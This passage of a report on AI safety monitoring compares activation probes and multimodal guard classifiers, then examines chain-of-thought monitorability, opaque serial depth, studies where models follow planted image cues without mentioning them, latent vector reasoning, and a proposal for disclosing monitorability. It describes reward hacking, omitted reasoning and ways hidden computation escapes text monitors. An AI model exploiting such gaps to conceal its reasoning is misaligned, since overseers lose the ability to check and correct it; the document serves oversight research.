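These results suggest that image tokens could dominate an averaging probe's score, just as the harmless code did. By contrast, one of Google's variants, which took the highest score at any single token, missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. If pictures push scores towards the harmful side, such a probe could flag nearly every photograph.

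In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI described a probe on the company's own model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, reads one layer's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled chunks of sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. Each chunk is a single request, action or explanation, so the labels let the probe learn where in a session the harm occurs.

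The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, used as a text classifier, caught 72.7%. The tools differed mostly in where they located the harm within a session, since the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3.

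Alfano and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the input. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. On isolated requests, which were unlike its training data, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked on Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attackers had not had a chance to adapt to the probe.

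All of these tests used text, but the same method of fixing a threshold and then changing the input would also measure coverage for images or sound. Kimi K3 would be a good place to start, because it accepts images and, as Alfano and colleagues note, the company Goodfire has already built cyber probes for it.

### Cost, access and upkeep

| | Transcript and text classifier | Multimodal guard | Probe |
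|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Transcription and one classification | A run of a separate model, with 3 to 12 billion parameters in the examples above | Very little, because the activations already exist |
| Access to the protected model | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Activations |
| Moving to a new model | Reuse it | Reuse it | Refit it |
| Changing the rules | Depends on the classifier | A new written policy, for Nemotron | New labels and training |

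Google's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a large language model classifier. Reflection's probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's graphics cards, and by 0.6% when it had its own card. Guard models are slower, but the small ones are still practical. Singh and colleagues report that Nemotron classifies a message with an image in 76 milliseconds, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4. A guard model that writes out its reasoning takes longer.

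Outsiders can run a guard on any model whose inputs and outputs they can collect, including a closed one, but only the developer of a closed model can fit a probe to it. Refitting a probe for a new model takes less work than starting again because the labels can be reused. Reflection ran conversations produced by other models through Beam to get Beam's activations. Doing the same for a new model would mean processing about 2 billion tokens. For images, a developer would first need a similarly large labelled set of pictures paired with requests.

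Developers can also combine the two kinds of tool. Kramár and colleagues tested a setup in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either tool alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending every prompt.

This saving depends on the probe giving uncertain scores to the prompts that need a closer look. Suppose harmful text scores 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the system accepts anything below 1 without passing it to the language model. About 2% of harmful text gets through unexamined. If adding a picture lowers the scores by 2, half of the harmful prompts with pictures fall below 1, and the language model never receives them, however good it is at judging images. Until someone has tested the probe on pictures, it would be safer to send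 every prompt with a picture straight to a multimodal guard.

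## Models that reason about images: what the written reasoning leaves out

A chain-of-thought monitor needs neither the model's activations nor its own image encoder, but its only information about an image is what the model writes down.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this kind of monitoring can work. The first is that models have a habit of writing down what they intend to do. For example, models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But further training could remove this habit, and a model might drop it if it learned that someone was reading.

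The second reason is the structure of a transformer. While the network computes a token, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a late layer back to an early one. The number of layers therefore limits the length of a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. To go further, the model has to write a token and start again from the first layer, so any longer chain passes through written tokens.

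Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. The tokens might not mean what they appear to mean, and a model could write down harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning. This last limit is important for images because a model may need no written steps to recognise two bottles of cleaning product and recall that they react. The structural argument therefore gives little assurance that the chemicals will appear in the written reasoning.

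### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the structural argument a numerical measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do between one readable point and the next. To measure it, they break the network into gates that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Gates that don't depend on each other run at the same time and together count as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

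The depth of a function *f* is then

depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (the longest path through *C*),

where the circuits must be of reasonable size, since a gigantic lookup table could compute anything in very few steps. Finding the true minimum is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes *f* gives an upper bound.

Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output.

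| Part | What happens in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, then set negative results to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products, set negative results to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The same counting works for Google's Gemma 3 models. The 1-billion-parameter version has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each layer adds 169 steps. The other four cover the whole context and add 181 steps each at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The input and output stages add 48, which brings the bound to 4,490. The bounds for the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662. Doubling the context of the smallest model adds only 8 steps.

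The absolute figures depend on the counting rules, so comparisons between models make sense only when the same rules are used for each. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, allows gates that do more in one step and gets 1,954 for the same 1-billion-parameter model.

### What an image encoder adds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues start their Gemma calculation at a text token and include no term for an image encoder. If the input is a photograph, the last thing a person can inspect before the model's first word is the photograph itself. The computation between the two passes through the encoder and then the language model.

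Redwood's approximate formula for a standard transformer gives an idea of the size of this effect:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

where the width is how many numbers each vector contains. Take an encoder with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 256 patches, and a language model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 4,096 tokens. The encoder comes to 1,560 and the language model to 2,464, so the path from a picture is about 63% longer than the path from text. These are invented but ordinary sizes, and the formula is only a rough guide for encoders.

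The encoder runs once per picture, so the depth it adds doesn't grow with the length of the answer. An encoder-free model avoids this extra depth, but its own early layers have to recognise the objects, which leaves fewer layers for reasoning about them before the model writes its first word.

### Cues planted in text and in pictures

Depth describes what an architecture permits. To find out what models actually leave out of their reasoning, researchers plant a cue that should be irrelevant, check whether it changes the answer, and then look for it in the reasoning. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, May 2025) applied this test to twelve models that accept images, using 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and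 one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measured the cue's effect.

| Cue in the text | Corresponding cue in the picture |
|---|---|
| A hint in the question that names an answer | The same kind of hint printed over the photograph |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

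GPT-4.1 then read the reasoning for each answer that a cue had changed. It judged whether the reasoning cited the cue as grounds for the answer, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it.

Many of the cues changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Balasubramanian and colleagues chart the sizes of these effects and how often each cue appeared in the reasoning. The eight models without reinforcement learning on reasoning almost never gave a planted cue as a reason, however strongly it affected them. The four with this training (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) mentioned cues much more often, but they mentioned cues in images less often than cues in text. They hardly ever mentioned a thicker box or an object's position.

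The exact figures cover two cues that occur naturally in photographs. In the first test, models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the background could mislead them. In the second, they classified celebrities as blond or not blond, and the person's sex could mislead them, because blond hair is more common among the women in the collection than among the men.

| Model | Bird, helpful background | Bird, misleading background | Gave background as a reason | Hair, sex helpful | Hair, sex misleading | Gave sex as a reason |
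|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 86% | 81% | 81% | 76% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |

In their reasoning, the twelve models cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases and the person's sex in at most 1%. Both cues are visual, so that alone can't explain why a model leaves one out. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when relying on it looks reasonable, as it does when a lake helps identify a bird but not when a person's sex is used to decide whether they are blond. Many models did mention the person's sex in their reasoning without giving it as a reason, so a monitor that searched for the word would find it but miss the influence.

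A monitor might do better by looking for cases where the model reasons towards one answer and then abruptly gives another. These switches were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, even in some cases where the model never mentioned the cue, but they were less common for cues in pictures.

### When naming a cue goes with more errors

In *Beyond What They Say* (November 2026), Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues asked whether a model that names a cue in its reasoning is better at resisting it. They started with questions that each model answered correctly without a cue. In one condition they added marks to the picture that pointed to a wrong option, and in another they also added a sentence that pointed to the same option. A language model then labelled whether the reasoning referred to each cue.

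On 50 scenes of coloured polygons, the marks alone led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the wrong answer they endorsed in 88% of scenes, including 80% where it didn't mention the marks. Adding the sentence raised wrong answers to 98% but cut those that mentioned neither cue to 12%. An overseer who tracked only errors that mentioned neither cue would have recorded a large improvement even though the model gave more wrong answers.

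The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, 41 came with reasoning that didn't mention the marks (35 mentioned only the sentence and 6 mentioned neither cue). The reasoning mentioned both cues in 5 cases and only the marks in 3.

The next table gives the number of endorsed wrong answers for all four models, with the number that mentioned no cue in brackets.

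| Model | Polygons, marks only | Polygons, marks and sentence | Photographs, marks only | Photographs, marks and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 (40) | 49 of 50 (6) | 19 of 68 (19) | 57 of 68 (49 or 50) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 (2) | 24 of 48 (0) | 0 of 45 (0) | 8 of 45 (2) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 (4) | 33 of 33 (0) | 12 of 41 (12) | 27 of 41 (14) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 of 18 (7) | 16 of 18 (11) | 8 of 26 (7) | 24 of 26 (23) |

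The results on photographs complicate any simple contrast between text and pictures. On these images, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 usually followed the cues without mentioning either, even though one cue was a plain sentence in the prompt.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn that the marks and the sentence were not equally noticeable and did not supply the same information. Adding the sentence strengthened the suggestion, repeated it and made it easier to mention at the same time, so the experiment can't show that models are worse at reporting visual influences than written ones. The researchers also didn't test whether the models could identify the marks when asked, so an omission might mean that a model never recognised them as an endorsement. As with the adapter models whose image tokens held correct answers that they failed to give, it would take a further test to tell whether a model missed the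 endorsement or recognised it and left it out.

Asking the model to disclose more did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, a prompt that told Qwen2.5-VL to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues cut unacknowledged errors from 6 to 0, but 39 of the 40 answers were wrong with or without it. On 65 photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83% to 95%.

### What these studies can't say about architecture

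Both teams varied the cue without changing the models, so neither isolated the effect of how images enter a model. Casually comparing models could be misleading, as the bird test shows. Llama 3.2 Vision, which takes in images through cross-attention, cited the background least often. LLaVA-CoT, a version of Llama 3.2 Vision fine-tuned to write structured reasoning, cited it most often. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference of 53 percentage points must come from training.

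A proper comparison would need models that differ only in how they take in images, such as the adapter and cross-attention models that NVIDIA built from the same language model and data. It would also need cues that influence answers equally. A researcher could put the same sentence in the prompt or in the picture, adjust the size of the text in the picture until both versions changed the same number of answers, and then compare how often the reasoning mentioned the sentence.

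### Reasoning in vectors

In the cue studies, the models still reason in words, and a monitor has something to read even if the cue is missing from it. Latent visual reasoning replaces some or all of the words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, describe the usual form. When a model writes normally, it uses its final-layer vector *h*ᵢ to choose a token, then looks up that token's vector *E* as the next input. In latent mode it skips the token:

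next input = *E*(token chosen from *h*ᵢ) when writing,

next input = *φ*(*h*ᵢ) in latent mode,

where *φ* is an optional learned conversion. The model enters latent mode after it produces a start marker, feeds vectors back to itself for a number of steps that the developers usually fix in advance, and returns to writing after an end marker.

Feeding vectors back into a model, instead of written tokens, is useful because shapes and positions are hard to put into words. A vector also has room for much more information. Choosing one token from Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 conveys at most 18 bits, while a vector in the 4-billion-parameter version has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits. But each of these latent steps lengthens the computation that oversight tools can't read. Taking 20 of them could multiply that model's opaque serial depth by about 20, from 6,206 to about 124,000.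 An image encoder also adds to this depth, but only once.

*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loop because sequential steps are slow and accumulate errors. It adds a fixed number of special tokens, for example 20, after the question. The model computes the activations at all these positions in parallel, and the answer's tokens can attend to them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three stages to use the tokens. First they trained it on worked examples that mix written steps with intermediate pictures, such as a jigsaw with one more piece in place. At each special token, the activation *h* had to predict the next word of the example or resemble the encoder's average vector *v* for the next picture, with a loss of 1 − cos(*h*, *v*). Next they removed the worked steps and trained on the final answer alone, which left the activations free to hold anything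 useful. Finally they rewarded correct answers with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on four sets of spatial problems was 3 percentage points higher on average than with the best alternative they tried, and 16 points higher on one set of visual puzzles.

Suppose a model gets the photograph of two cleaning products and the question about mixing them. The table shows what a text monitor would receive if the model worked through the problem in the steps listed.

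| What the model works out | Written reasoning | Vectors fed back | Mull-Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left bottle is bleach | A sentence naming bleach | A start marker | The same special tokens as for any other input |
| The right bottle contains ammonia | A sentence naming ammonia | Nothing readable | Nothing further |
| The mixture gives off toxic gas | A sentence about the gas | Nothing readable, then an end marker | Nothing further |
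| What to tell the user | The answer | The answer | The answer |

An output classifier can still check the answer, but an overseer can no longer see how the model reached it, for instance whether it recognised the danger and gave instructions anyway. To find out, the overseer would have to fit a probe, as with the vector that passes between the two models in Figure's robots.

Mull-Tokens also show a limit of using opaque serial depth as a warning sign. The model computes all the special tokens in one pass, so they add almost nothing to the depth. That rules out a long hidden chain of reasoning, but the monitor still has no written steps to read, and a short hidden chain may be enough to recognise a hazard in a photograph.

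### Evidence that the vectors hold little

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that these vectors carry less hidden information in current models than the design allows. Li and colleagues examined three models that feed vectors back, using 100 varied problems. The vectors at a given step were very similar whatever the picture or question, and they became more alike at later steps.

The researchers then replaced every latent vector in one of the models, Monet, with a single fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. They also wrote 30 new questions about details in pictures that Monet had already processed. Monet got 77% right when given the original picture, but when given only the latent vectors, it did worse than a model guessing from the question text.

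In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where the gains in accuracy come from, if not from the contents of the vectors. They studied Monet, another published method and one of their own, each at two stages of training, and changed one component at a time.

- Replacing the contents of the vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.
- When they removed the picture but supplied vectors computed with it present, one model's accuracy rose from 22.8% to only 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the picture. Few examples were usable in this test.
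- When they moved vectors from one problem to another, the model gave the first problem's answer 5% to 13% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.
- They also took the problems that a model solved only with latent reasoning, and kept the start and end markers but removed the vectors between them. In most settings of two of the three methods, the model still solved 78% to 100% of these problems.

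The markers seem to act partly as a switch. Blanking them out lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points in two of the six settings, but it barely affected Monet. In the other methods, attention was also more concentrated on particular parts of the picture during the latent steps. Guo and colleagues note that these steps may still help by directing attention or providing extra computation.

This is fairly good news for monitoring, but it applies to small models that had access to the photograph throughout. A model with that access has little need to store visual facts in its vectors. A model that lost access to the picture, or had to plan over many steps, might use its vectors more. Neither team tested Mull-Tokens, which Ray and colleagues found to work better after training on worked examples than when they only added computation.

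Li and colleagues also showed that developers may not need hidden reasoning to match Monet's accuracy. They converted Monet's training examples into text that describes each visual operation, such as zooming in on a sign. A model trained on this text produced readable reasoning and beat Monet by 4.0% and 4.9% on two benchmarks.

### Monitoring written and latent reasoning side by side

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov compared how hard it is to monitor latent and written reasoning, using text only. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer directly, to reason in words, or to reason in vectors using one of two methods, CODI or SIM-CoT. They then trained every version to exploit hints. A monitor had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing the answer the model gave when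 there was no hint.

The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance) on new datasets, for a language model fine-tuned to read each model's text output and for a probe on the activations at the answer.

| Form of reasoning | Arithmetic, text monitor | Arithmetic, probe | Social questions, text monitor | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Words | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
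| Vectors, CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Vectors, SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The kind of task and access to activations mattered more than the form of reasoning. Written reasoning helped in arithmetic because following a hint tended to leave a visible contradiction. On the original arithmetic problems, the final answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. Questions about everyday life have no such check, since a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. In questions about pictures, a miscounted row of bottles might contradict the written working, while a judgement that a scene looks safe probably would not.

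These problems need only a few steps, so this comparison doesn't test the argument from depth. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of hint-following, and one was still close to chance on the new social questions.

### Redwood's proposal and the channels it covers

Outsiders usually can't tell which form of reasoning a closed model uses. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked AI companies to publish figures on how much hidden reasoning or communication their architectures allow. It suggested using opaque serial depth as the measure and having outside evaluators verify the figures. It also asked companies to share evidence of how well monitors work on their models, including tests in which someone trains the model to evade the monitor, and to publish a policy on architectures that make hidden reasoning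 easier. The disclosures would cover both released models and internal prototypes, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's without revealing the design. OpenAI's chief scientist has already made a similar statement, saying that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood acknowledges that the measure has flaws. For example, one operation in DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds 12,200 steps, although it handles only 16 numbers at a time and could hardly be used to hide a plan. But a switch from reasoning in words to feeding vectors back into the model would still stand out. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in words exceeds about 17,000 steps, and a thousand latent steps would multiply a model's depth by a thousand.

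Redwood's documents deal with pictures and sound mainly as something a model might produce.

| Channel | How Redwood's rules treat it | What a text-only monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph or recording from the user | No separate rule | Whatever the model writes about it |
| Pictures or sound generated during reasoning, with their ordinary meaning | Readable, so depth does not accumulate | Nothing |
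| Image patches trained to carry arbitrary information | Unreadable, so depth accumulates | Nothing |
| A component used only to generate images | Companies may leave it out | Nothing |

The second row is the hardest for text-side tools to handle. Redwood counts a picture as readable because a person can look at it, which is sensible for measuring hidden reasoning. But a model that sketched its plans would have a low reported depth even though a text-only monitor would miss every sketch. The company would need a multimodal monitor and separate tests of that monitor's coverage.

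The first row leaves a smaller gap. An encoder is part of the computation, so a strict reading of the definition would include it, but Redwood doesn't ask companies to give separate figures for paths that begin at a picture or a recording, and its outline of monitor tests doesn't include results by type of input. Both would be easy to add. An evaluator could give a model the same covert task in a typed instruction, a photograph and a spoken request, and report how often the monitor caught it each way.
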